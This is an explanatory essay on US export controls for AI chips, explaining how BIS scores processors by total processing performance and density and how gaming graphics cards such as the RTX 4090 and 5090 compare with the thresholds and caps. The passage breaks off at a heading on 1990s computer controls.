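# Should Powerful Consumer Graphics Cards Need Export Licences and Count Against National Chip Caps?

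## Consumer graphics cards, export licences and country tiers

The United States restricts exports of the fastest chips used for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these are accelerators, which data centres buy by the thousand to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the American company that sells most accelerators, is also the largest maker of chips for graphics cards, the boards that produce the images in a gaming computer. The two product lines share much of their engineering, and the fastest gaming cards now approach or exceed the performance limits in the US rules. The US government therefore has to decide how far controls meant for data centres should apply to consumer graphics cards.

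### What a graphics processor does

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does the same small calculation on many numbers at once. Games created the demand for it. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, and a game may redraw all of them sixty times a second. The chip can work out each pixel's colour independently, so the job can be split into millions of pieces that run in parallel. An ordinary processor (a CPU) has fewer and more complex cores, each good at long and varied chains of instructions. Nvidia's large GB202 graphics chip has 192 "streaming multiprocessors", according to Chips and Cheese's technical study *Blackwell*. These are the closest thing a GPU has to CPU cores, and each handles many numbers in parallel.

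Games also have to place objects in a scene, which means multiplying long lists of coordinates by grids of numbers called matrices. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, spends most of its time on the same operation. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned values, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications. None of them depends on another, so a GPU can do many at once, just as it does with the dots on a screen. Nvidia later added tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of a matrix in one step. They speed up machine learning, but gaming cards also have them, and games use them to enlarge and sharpen images.

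### One chip, several products

A large chip is expensive to design, and Nvidia uses the same one in products for different buyers. In 2022 it built the GeForce RTX 4090, then its flagship gaming card, around a chip called AD102. It also put the chip in a card for professional workstations, described in TechPowerUp's *RTX 6000 Ada Generation*, and in the L40, a card for data centres. TechPowerUp lists the workstation card and the L40 with 568 working tensor cores each, and Nvidia had switched off a few of the chip's units in both.

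Nvidia did much the same with GB202 in 2025. The RTX 5090 gaming card uses 170 of the chip's 192 units. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close* describes a professional card that uses 188 and comes in two workstation versions and a server version, all with the same core specifications. The professional card has 96 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the gaming card. The server version has no fans and relies on the server's airflow because, Nvidia explains, it is designed for servers that hold several cards. Gaming and server cards of the same generation therefore differ largely in how many units Nvidia enables, how much memory it adds, how it cools the board and whom it sells the card to.

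The H100, the accelerator that became the standard for training large AI models, uses a different chip, GH100. The Next Platform calls it "very different" from AD102, although the two have nearly the same number of transistors (80 billion against 76.3 billion), and places the L40 among products for visualisation, rendering and running trained models. Gaming cards are thus closely related to some data-centre cards, but less closely to the chips that worry export officials most. Even so, in a paper on the design of the RTX 4090, Nvidia ranked AD102's architecture as the second most powerful in the world, behind only the H100's.

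### Licences, exceptions and caps

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission for certain shipments abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, oversees exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. About 95 percent of exported items need no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's leading chips, but BIS claims authority over such chips because their production relies on American technology.

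An export licence is permission for a specific transaction. BIS reviews each application and approves it, denies it or approves it with conditions. It publishes in advance the default it will apply. Under a "presumption of approval" BIS will usually grant the licence unless something looks wrong, while under a "presumption of denial" the applicant has to persuade BIS not to refuse. Because the default can differ by country, the same licence requirement can be a formality for one buyer and close to a ban for another.

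A licence exception lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship a controlled item without an individual licence. The item stays on the control list. Some exceptions have much stricter conditions than others. Notified Advanced Computing, listed on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *License exceptions* page, requires the exporter to notify BIS before shipping, and the notice can cover only one end user and no distributor.

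A quantity cap limits the total that may go to one place, even if every buyer is trustworthy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set caps for most countries and applied them through the licensing system. It measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), a score based on peak computing speed. Each licence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) granted used up part of the destination country's allowance. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), applications had a presumption of approval until the allowance ran out, after which BIS would refuse them.

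Many chips did not count against the national allowance. Companies that passed a security review could become "validated end users", with limits of their own. A buyer could also get up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs a year under an exception for small orders. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the overwhelming majority of chip orders in that small-order category. The caps were therefore aimed at very large concentrations of computing power and would not have affected most individual sales.

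### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The present controls began on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced that advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, would join the control list. The package also covered chip-making equipment and supercomputers. The controls targeted China, and the stated concern was military use in weapons design, battlefield decision-making and autonomous systems.

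A year later BIS rewrote the tests. The 2022 version had been based on a chip's speed and its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. The October 2023 rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) summarised on 17 October, dropped the interconnect test and added one for performance relative to chip area. Gaming cards are fast but have slow links to one another, so speed alone could now bring one under control. BIS evidently saw the problem, since the same rule contained an exemption for consumer chips. For "a small number of high-end gaming chips" the rule required notice instead of granting a full exemption, and the government had 25 days to decide whether a shipment could go ahead or needed a licence. The rule also extended chip licensing beyond China to the other countries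 under a US arms embargo, and to further countries in the Middle East and Central Asia.

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any destination, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was. It also controlled the weights (the learned numbers) of the most powerful unpublished AI models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply.

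The rule divided countries into three tiers, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists in full. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, where buyers could get chips with few restrictions. Tier 3 was Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, where BIS would presume denial for any quantity. Tier 2 was every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Brazil and Singapore. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts approximately 120 countries in Tier 2, but subtracting the other two tiers from the world's roughly 195 states leaves closer to 150. Only Tier 2 countries had national caps, each of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 high-end accelerators. The restrictions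 also depended on where a buyer's parent company was based, so a buyer in Germany with a Chinese parent faced the Tier 3 presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already set up a public dashboard on its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* page to track how much of its allowance each country had used. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the diplomatic harm of "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status, and promised a replacement.

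The formal rescission took eighteen months. In the meantime the old text stayed in the regulations and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The rescission came into force on 19 November 2026 as part of a longer rule, mainly about remote access. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad that housed chips the companies could not import, and such data centres now need a licence above a certain volume. The rule also removed the worldwide licence requirement, the tiers and the caps. It kept the worldwide reach of the controls over foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. The rule is "interim final", so it already binds exporters while BIS takes public comments until 19 January 2027.

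The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where earlier rules used "AI", so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is what those rules would have called an advanced AI chip. The wording changed because an executive order of 29 September 2026 made the new term the government's preferred one in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

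### Two separate questions

Requiring an export licence for a powerful consumer card and counting it against any national cap are separate decisions. People tend to confuse them, and the AI Diffusion Rule encouraged this by building its caps on top of its licences. BIS could require a licence for every flagship gaming card sent to a certain country, approve nearly all the applications, and leave the cards out of the country's total. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, some controlled chips did not count towards the caps because they were exported under a licence exception.

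It is harder to see how the reverse arrangement would work, with cards counting against the cap but needing no licence. BIS enforces a cap of the 2025 kind by refusing applications. If a card needs no licence, there is no application to refuse, so BIS would have to estimate the number of cards from sales or customs records and deduct it from the country's allowance for accelerators. That is possible in principle, but data-centre operators would lose part of their allowance to gamers whose purchases nobody had reviewed.

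The case for each measure also rests on different facts. Licensing lets officials examine the buyer, so its value depends on whether suspicious buyers actually acquire consumer cards and whether an application form would expose them. A cap limits a country's total, whoever the buyers are, so the value of counting consumer cards depends on whether those in the country's homes and offices add up to computing power that somebody could use for advanced AI. Someone could consistently accept the argument for licences and reject the one for counting.

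Both questions remain even though the caps are gone, partly because the hardware keeps improving. The chip in Nvidia's top gaming cards of 2020 had 28.3 billion transistors, its successor in 2022 had 76.3 billion, and GB202 has 92.2 billion. Transistor counts are only a rough guide to speed in AI work, but the limits in the rules are fixed. The fastest gaming cards already exceed them, and cheaper cards get closer with each generation.

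The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places where advanced chips need a licence, and it lets the Secretary of Commerce name others. Any consumer card that falls within the controlled category may therefore need a licence in more markets than it did in October.

The return of caps is more speculative. The administration that rescinded them called the policy behind them "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and its own rule contains no caps. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave a plausible forecast of how they might return. In that forecast, Washington would put controls on smuggling hotspots such as Malaysia and Thailand, smugglers would move elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America, and officials would tire of chasing them and go back to tiers. The new controls on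 Malaysia and Thailand fit the start of that forecast, and Brazil's place on the list may fit the next step, though none of this shows that officials would choose caps. If they did, they would not have to invent a way of adding up chips, because exporters and data-centre operators already have to total the scores of many chips under the remote-access control, which applies once a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. That total covers a site or a group of linked sites, while the AI Diffusion Rule's covered a country.

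## How the rules score a chip and what consumer cards score

Whether the export rules cover a graphics card depends on its chip. Control-list entry 3A090 covers chips, and 4A090 covers computers and boards that contain them. BIS sets the thresholds for processors using two numbers, TPP and performance density, which anyone can calculate from a specification sheet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the two measures in the October 2023 rule, partly in response to complaints about the previous version. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records 43 public submissions, one of which argued that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the controls. BIS disagreed but rewrote the entry to simplify the calculations. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the same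 formulas and thresholds. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule lists no new performance thresholds for chips.

### Total processing performance

The unit of work is the multiply-accumulate: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, or D = A × B + C. BIS takes the number of these steps a chip can do per second, in trillions, and calls it MacTOPS. By industry convention one multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the rate on a data sheet (in TOPS for whole numbers or TFLOPS for numbers with a decimal point) is twice the MacTOPS. BIS then multiplies by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input:

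TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The first two factors together are simply the data-sheet rate.

The RTX 4090's TPP follows from its specifications. The card has 512 tensor cores, each of which can do 256 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle, and it runs at 2.52 billion cycles a second. That makes 330.3 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, or 660.6 trillion operations, because each multiply-accumulate counts as two. Multiplying by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 5,285.

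The score includes bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can typically do twice as many operations a second at 8 bits as at 16. If its 16-bit rate is r, its score is 16 × r at 16 bits and 8 × 2r at 8 bits, which is the same. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 419 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 838 trillion at 8 bits and 1,676 trillion at 4 bits, and all three rates give a score of 6,704. Without this factor, a manufacturer could double or halve a chip's score by choosing which format to quote.

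The H20, an accelerator that Nvidia designed for China, follows the pattern at 16 and 8 bits, scoring 2,368 at both, but not at 32 or 64 bits. Its ordinary 32-bit units perform 44 trillion operations a second, for a score of 1,408, and at 64 bits it scores only 64. BIS uses the highest score.

Several counting rules prevent other adjustments to the score. If the two inputs differ in length, the longer one counts. The rate is the theoretical peak, which BIS assumes to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's own literature, so a chip that never reaches its peak in practice doesn't get a lower score. The rate must also be the "dense" one, which excludes any speedup from "sparsity". Recent Nvidia chips can skip some multiplications by zero if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA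 Datacenter GPUs?*, and this doubles their advertised speed.

Finally, a chip's total score is the sum of the scores of all its processing units. This matters for newer accelerators that join two pieces of silicon in one package. Read literally, the rule might also count a GPU's ordinary cores along with its tensor cores, but published scores leave them out. Including them would raise the H20's score from 2,368 to 3,776 and make it subject to export controls.

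Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 text, a factory that makes or packages an advanced chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It can overcome the presumption if an approved or authorised designer attests to the TPP and density, or if the factory or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The RTX 4090's chip has more than twice that many, so it would need the designer's attestation. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. The presumption applies only to factories and packagers.

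### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would leave an obvious way round it. A buyer who could not get one large chip could buy several smaller ones, each below the limit, and link them. BIS therefore also divides the score by the size of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and its area is measured in square millimetres. A small chip with modern circuits has a high density even if its total score is low.

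When BIS measures a chip's area, it counts only logic dies made with "non-planar" transistors, the raised designs used in modern manufacturing. A company therefore cannot lower a chip's density by attaching a large piece of silicon made with older, flat transistors. Memory built into the processor counts towards the area, but separate memory chips do not. Switched-off units also count, so a cut-down card has a lower density than a full card with the same chip.

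### The thresholds

Entry 3A090 has two tiers for processors. A chip belongs in 3A090.a if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

It belongs in 3A090.b if it has either:

- a TPP of 2,400 or more but less than 4,800, and a performance density of 1.6 or more but less than 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a performance density of 3.2 or more but less than 5.92.

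Summaries of the rules sometimes omit the last test for 3A090.b. *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026), a guide for companies, gives only the first test, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly think that a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 4 was not controlled.

A chip at the density threshold of 5.92 would need an area of 811 square millimetres to score 4,800, which is close to the largest area that chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure (about 858). The density test therefore catches smaller chips that have as much performance for their area as a very large chip at the main limit.

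To stay out of the lower tier, a data-centre processor made from one die must in practice have a TPP below 2,400. At 2,400, it would need a density below 1.6, and so an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres, which is larger than any single die can be. Between 1,600 and 2,400, it stays out only if its area in square millimetres is more than its TPP divided by 3.2.

Nvidia's China products from late 2023 fit these gaps closely. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists the specifications of three data-centre products that were then rumoured. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, which was 32 below the practical ceiling, and a density of 2.9. The L20 had a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.13, which was below the limit of 3.2. The L2 had a density of 5.2, which would have put it in the lower tier, but its TPP of 1,544 was under the 1,600 floor.

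### What the cards score

The table applies the formulas to ten gaming and data-centre products, using dense rates and die areas derived from Nvidia's and AMD's specifications. AMD is Nvidia's main rival in graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 50 series and AMD's RX 9070 XT went on sale in 2025. The last column gives the result of the numerical tests before any allowance for consumer products.

| Product | Market | Dense 8-bit rate (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Numerical result |
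|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| H100 | Data centre | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a, on TPP |
| L4 | Data centre | 242 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a, on density |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 838 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | 3A090.a, on TPP |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 660.6 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, on TPP |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 588.5 | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 | 3A090.a, on density |
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 450.2 | 3,602 | 378 | 9.5 | 3A090.a, on density |
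| RX 9070 XT | Gaming | 389.3 | 3,114 | 357 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, on density |
| RTX 5070 Ti | Gaming | 351.5 | 2,812 | 378 | 7.4 | 3A090.a, on density |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 320.5 | 2,564 | 294 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, on density |
| RTX 5070 | Gaming | 247 | 1,976 | 263 | 7.5 | 3A090.a, on density |

Both flagships exceed the main limit, the RTX 4090 by 10 percent and the RTX 5090 by 40 percent. The RTX 4090 D, the version of the 4090 that Nvidia made for China, scores 92 points below the limit. The H100 has a TPP more than three times the limit.

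Published scores are often wrong, usually because of errors in handling sparsity. Tom's Hardware gives the H100 a TPP of 7,912. The article halves the chip's 16-bit rate of 989 trillion operations per second on the assumption that it includes sparsity, but 989 is already the dense rate, and the sparse rate is 1,979. The correct calculation, 989 × 16, gives about 15,800. The article also gives the RTX 4070 Ti the L4's score of 1,936. Both products use the same chip, but the gaming card runs it faster and scores 2,564.

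Advertising can mislead in the other direction. The RTX 5090 scores only 27 percent higher than the RTX 4090, but Nvidia advertises them with 3,352 and 1,321 "AI TOPS", which makes the newer card look two and a half times as fast. The first figure is for 4-bit numbers and the second for 8-bit numbers, and both assume sparsity. To get the scores, each figure is halved to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplied by its bit length.

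### Mid-range cards pass the data-centre test

Every gaming card in the table meets the numerical definition of 3A090.a, the stricter of the two tiers. That includes the RTX 5070, a mid-range card with less than a third of the RTX 5090's score. Its score of 1,976 is well below 4,800, but it qualifies because that score is above the 1,600 floor and its density of 7.5 is above 5.92.

Six of the eight gaming cards fall outside the entry only because of a note to it, the consumer exclusion. The note exempts a chip from 3A090.a and 3A090.b if it is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 each have a TPP of 4,800 or more, so they stay in the entry, although they may qualify for the lighter notification procedure for high-end gaming chips.

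The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti show how much the note matters. Both use the AD104 chip design, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, has the higher TPP and density. Yet only the L4 falls under 3A090.a, because Nvidia sells it for servers.

Without the exclusion, the controls would reach far below the flagships. The cutoff would fall between the RTX 5070 and the next card down, the RTX 5060 Ti, whose TPP of about 1,520 is under the floor. BIS could bring most of the upper half of the gaming market under licence without changing any threshold, either by deleting the note or by reading "designed or marketed" more broadly.

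BIS chose the density test to identify small data-centre chips that could replace a large one, but a gaming card such as the RTX 5070 can pass it without being as useful for AI as those chips. Any recent GPU is likely to have high density, since each generation of manufacturing fits more arithmetic into the same area.

### What the score leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic once it has the data. It doesn't measure memory capacity, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves from memory to the processor), or how fast the processor can exchange data with other chips. A comparison of the RTX 5090 with the H20 shows how poorly TPP can predict these.

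| | RTX 5090 | H20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| TPP | 6,704 | 2,368 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Fastest link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| 8-bit operations possible per byte read from memory | 468 | 74 |

The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 2.8 times the TPP of the H20, but a third of the memory and less than half the bandwidth. The H20 also has NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection between GPUs, while the RTX 5090 has to communicate with other GPUs through the computer's general-purpose expansion slot.

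The bottom row divides each chip's 8-bit speed by its memory bandwidth. The RTX 5090 could do 468 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If a program needs only 50 operations per byte, most of the card's arithmetic units will be idle while data loads, and the H20 will finish sooner despite its lower score. Text generation by a large language model is often like this, because the processor has to reread the model's learned numbers for each new piece of text. The RTX 5090 is faster when a program reuses each number many times.

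Much of the difference comes from the type of memory. Data-centre accelerators such as the H20 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. Gaming cards use GDDR, which is slower and cheaper. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 16-bit computing speed has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double. If that continues, memory will limit more programs, and peak computing speed will be a poorer guide to what a chip can do.

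Even as a measure of arithmetic, TPP overstates what gaming cards can do in AI training. Training commonly multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps the running totals in 32 bits to reduce rounding errors. Nvidia limits the RTX 4090 to half speed in this mode, or 165 trillion operations a second. The H100 does 989 trillion, six times as many, although its TPP is only three times as high. The rule uses the highest result across formats, so the limit does not lower the RTX 4090's score.

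These omissions matter most when officials add scores together, as the AI Diffusion Rule's country caps required and the remote-access control still requires. Fewer than two and a half RTX 5090s then count as one H100, and one RTX 5090 counts as almost three H20s. Neither ratio is plausible for work that depends on memory or on fast links between chips.

### How memory bandwidth entered the rules

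BIS first put a memory test into 3A090 in December 2024, when it added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers HBM that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of package. The paragraph is aimed at memory sold as a component. It does not cover memory already packaged with a chip whose main function is processing, so it did not restrict the H20.

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025. BIS then sent Nvidia and AMD "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on a named company without changing the published rule. According to *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, the letters effectively stopped exports of the H20 and AMD's MI308. BIS approved licences for both in August. Nvidia told investors that its licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect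 bandwidth or a combination of the two. By using bandwidth as a criterion, BIS in effect conceded that a low TPP did not make a chip harmless.

Bandwidth entered the published licensing policy for processors on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) confirms the figures that press reports had given. For exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review if a chip has:

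- a TPP of less than 21,000; and
- a "total DRAM bandwidth" of less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

DRAM is a computer's ordinary working memory. The definition covers both HBM and GDDR, so a gaming card's memory counts in the same way as an accelerator's. The exporter must also meet conditions on supply, security and testing. One of them limits the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau to half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers.

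BIS names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X seems to have set the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes a second. The H100 is below both limits, although *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* puts it above them.

The effect of the change depends heavily on the measure used. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that it could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is a 6.7-fold reduction, which matches the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's. But the H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth, so a Chinese company whose work is limited by memory bandwidth would gain much less from access to the H200 than one would expect from its TPP. The H200 still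 needs a licence, so "uncontrolled" overstates how easily such a company could get it.

The January 2026 limits determine how BIS reviews a licence application, while the thresholds in 3A090 determine whether a chip needs a licence. A chip below the 2026 limits still needs a licence if it needed one before. BIS did not add a bandwidth test to 3A090.a or 3A090.b, so a new chip with the H20's combination of slow arithmetic and fast memory could still fall outside the published thresholds. The RTX 5090, with a TPP of 6,704, exceeds the 3A090 limit but is far below both 2026 limits, so an application to ship it from the United States to China could in principle get case-by-case review.

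Applicants must also report a chip's interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory packaged with it. An American laboratory independent of the parties must check the figures before shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines interconnect bandwidth as the combined transfer rate in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. It set no maximum for either figure.

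## What happens to fixed thresholds as consumer hardware improves

BIS has kept its main limit at 4,800 since its first chip rule, on 7 October 2022. The RTX 4090, the first gaming card to exceed it, went on sale five days later and at first escaped control only because the rule applied to chips that also had a fast link to other chips. How many more gaming cards will cross the limit, and how soon, depends on how quickly each class of card improves, and those rates have differed widely.

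### Four generations of cards

Nvidia sells each generation as a range, with a flagship at the top and cheaper cards below it. The 80-class and 70-class take their names from the last two digits of the model number. The last four flagships were the RTX 2080 Ti, 3090, 4090 and 5090.

| Generation | Flagship launch | Flagship TPP | 80-class TPP | 70-class TPP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RTX 20 | September 2018 | 1,722 | 1,289 | 956 |
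| RTX 30 | September 2020 | 2,278 | 1,905 | 1,300 |
| RTX 40 | October 2022 | 5,285 | 3,119 | 1,866 |
| RTX 50 | January 2025 | 6,704 | 3,602 | 1,976 |
| Average growth per generation | | 57% | 41% | 27% |
| Doubling time | | 3.2 years | 4.3 years | 6.1 years |

The scores for the last three generations are the dense 8-bit rates that Nvidia published with the RTX 50 series, multiplied by eight. The University of Tübingen's *Rtx 2080 ti* gives the dense 8-bit rate for the 2018 flagship. The scores for the other two 2018 cards are calculated from their tensor cores and clock speeds. The RTX 2070 has 288 tensor cores and runs at 1,620 MHz, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Turing GeForce RTX Technology & Architecture*, and each core does 64 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per cycle. That makes 59.7 trillion operations a second and a TPP of 956. Guru3D's *The Turing GPU* lists 368 tensor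 cores for the RTX 2080, which runs at 1,710 MHz. Nvidia's versions of these cards ran slightly faster. Its RTX 2080 Ti, which it rated at 113.8 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores 1,821.

The flagship's score rose unevenly, by 32 percent in 2020, 132 percent in 2022 and 27 percent in 2025. In 2022 Nvidia moved from a Samsung manufacturing process to a finer one at TSMC, which let it fit nearly three times as many transistors into slightly less space. It stayed with the TSMC process for the RTX 50 series in 2025. With no denser circuits available, it made the flagship chip 23 percent larger and let the card draw 28 percent more power, which accounts for most of the 2025 gain.

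The 70-class's score has grown slowly for a different reason, which is that Nvidia has given the class smaller chips. The chip shrank from 393 square millimetres in 2020 to 295 in the next generation and 263 in 2025, and the score fell from 57 percent of the flagship's to 29 percent. Nvidia could have put a bigger chip in the RTX 5070 but chose not to. A class name is a commercial label, so any forecast for "the 70-class" is partly a forecast of Nvidia's pricing.

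Mid-range cards have already crossed the lower threshold in 3A090, which combines TPP with performance density. The RTX 3070 fell below it. The RTX 4070, launched in April 2023, was the first card of its class to cross it, with a TPP of 1,866 and a density of 6.3. Only the consumer exclusion keeps these cards outside the entry, and that exclusion ends at a TPP of 4,800.

### When each class reaches 4,800

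The flagship consumer card passed the threshold in October 2022. To reach it, the 80-class card needs 33 percent more performance and the 70-class card needs 143 percent more. The table projects both classes under two sets of assumptions.

| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Next generation | First half of 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Gap between later generations | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| Growth per generation | The class's largest gain so far (80-class 64%, 70-class 44%) | The class's latest gain (80-class 15%, 70-class 6%) |
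| 80-class passes 4,800 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 70-class passes 4,800 | 2031 | After 2060 |

The shortage of memory chips in 2026 gives Nvidia a reason to postpone new gaming cards or make fewer of them. The slow case therefore assumes a delay of about a year, which is a guess. The shortage should affect release dates much more than TPP scores, because TPP does not measure memory. A faster chip would score higher even if it had no more memory than its predecessor.

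With each class's average growth and the fast schedule, the 80-class still passes the limit in 2027, at about 5,070, while the 70-class takes until 2033. The 80-class result looks fairly robust. The class now needs a 33 percent gain, and it gained 48 percent in 2020 and 64 percent in 2022. Only the generation that reused the old manufacturing process gained less than 33 percent. Even in the slow case, the class reaches 4,802 in the second generation, though Nvidia could bring that back under the limit by lowering the clock speed, and it has an incentive to do so. It sold the RTX 4090 D in China at about 2 percent under the limit, and it could do the same with a whole class.

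A change in number formats could bring the dates forward. A chip's TPP is usually the same at 8 bits and at 4, but not on the B300, Nvidia's top accelerator of 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it at 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. These speeds give TPPs of 36,000 and 56,000, and the higher figure is the one that counts. If Nvidia gave a card like the RTX 5080 the same kind of 4-bit unit and changed nothing else, its TPP would rise from 3,602 to about 5,600. The card would lose the consumer exclusion even though it was no faster at 8-bit or 16-bit work.

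### Crossing the line while falling behind

Gaming cards are getting closer to the limit and further from the best accelerators at the same time.

| Year | Gaming flagship | TPP | Top Nvidia accelerator | TPP | Gaming card's share |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | RTX 2080 Ti | 1,722 | V100 | 2,000 | 86% |
| 2020 | RTX 3090 | 2,278 | A100 | 4,992 | 46% |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 | 5,285 | H100 | 15,832 | 33% |
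| 2025 | RTX 5090 | 6,704 | B300 | 56,000 | 12% |

In 2018 the best gaming card had 86 percent of the best accelerator's score and would have been well under today's limit. The RTX 5090 is well over the limit but has only 12 percent of the B300's score. Some of the latest drop comes from the B300's 4-bit rate, but with 8-bit numbers the share would still be 19 percent.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of each year's best Nvidia data-centre GPU has grown by 68.7 percent a year since 2007, doubling every 1.32 years. That rate probably overstates the current pace because it includes the one-off jump when Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017. The paper also reports a lower estimate of 36 percent a year from Epoch AI, a research group that covered a more mixed set of 170 devices. Both rates exceed the gaming flagship's average of about 24 percent a year.

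Data-centre customers have paid for much of that difference. In the same study, the launch price of the top data-centre GPU rose 22.7 percent a year and its power consumption rose 8.6 percent a year. Gaming cards have to fit a household's budget and electrical wiring. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 and the RTX 5080 at $999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs*, and the 5090 already draws 575 watts.

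The limit has also fallen relative to Nvidia's data-centre chips. When BIS chose 4,800, the figure was just below the score of the A100, which Nvidia had been selling for two years, and about 30 percent of the H100's. It is now less than 9 percent of the B300's.

Whether a fixed threshold remains suitable as consumer hardware improves depends on its purpose. If officials fear a particular use, such as simulating a weapon, an absolute threshold fits, because the computing power needed for that use doesn't depend on how fast other chips are. If they want to keep American developers ahead of Chinese ones, a chip matters in proportion to the best chip available, so a fixed threshold becomes stricter than necessary as chips improve. In 2022 BIS justified the controls mainly by military uses, which suggests an absolute threshold, but much of the later debate has been about the size of the American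 lead.

### The computer controls of the 1990s

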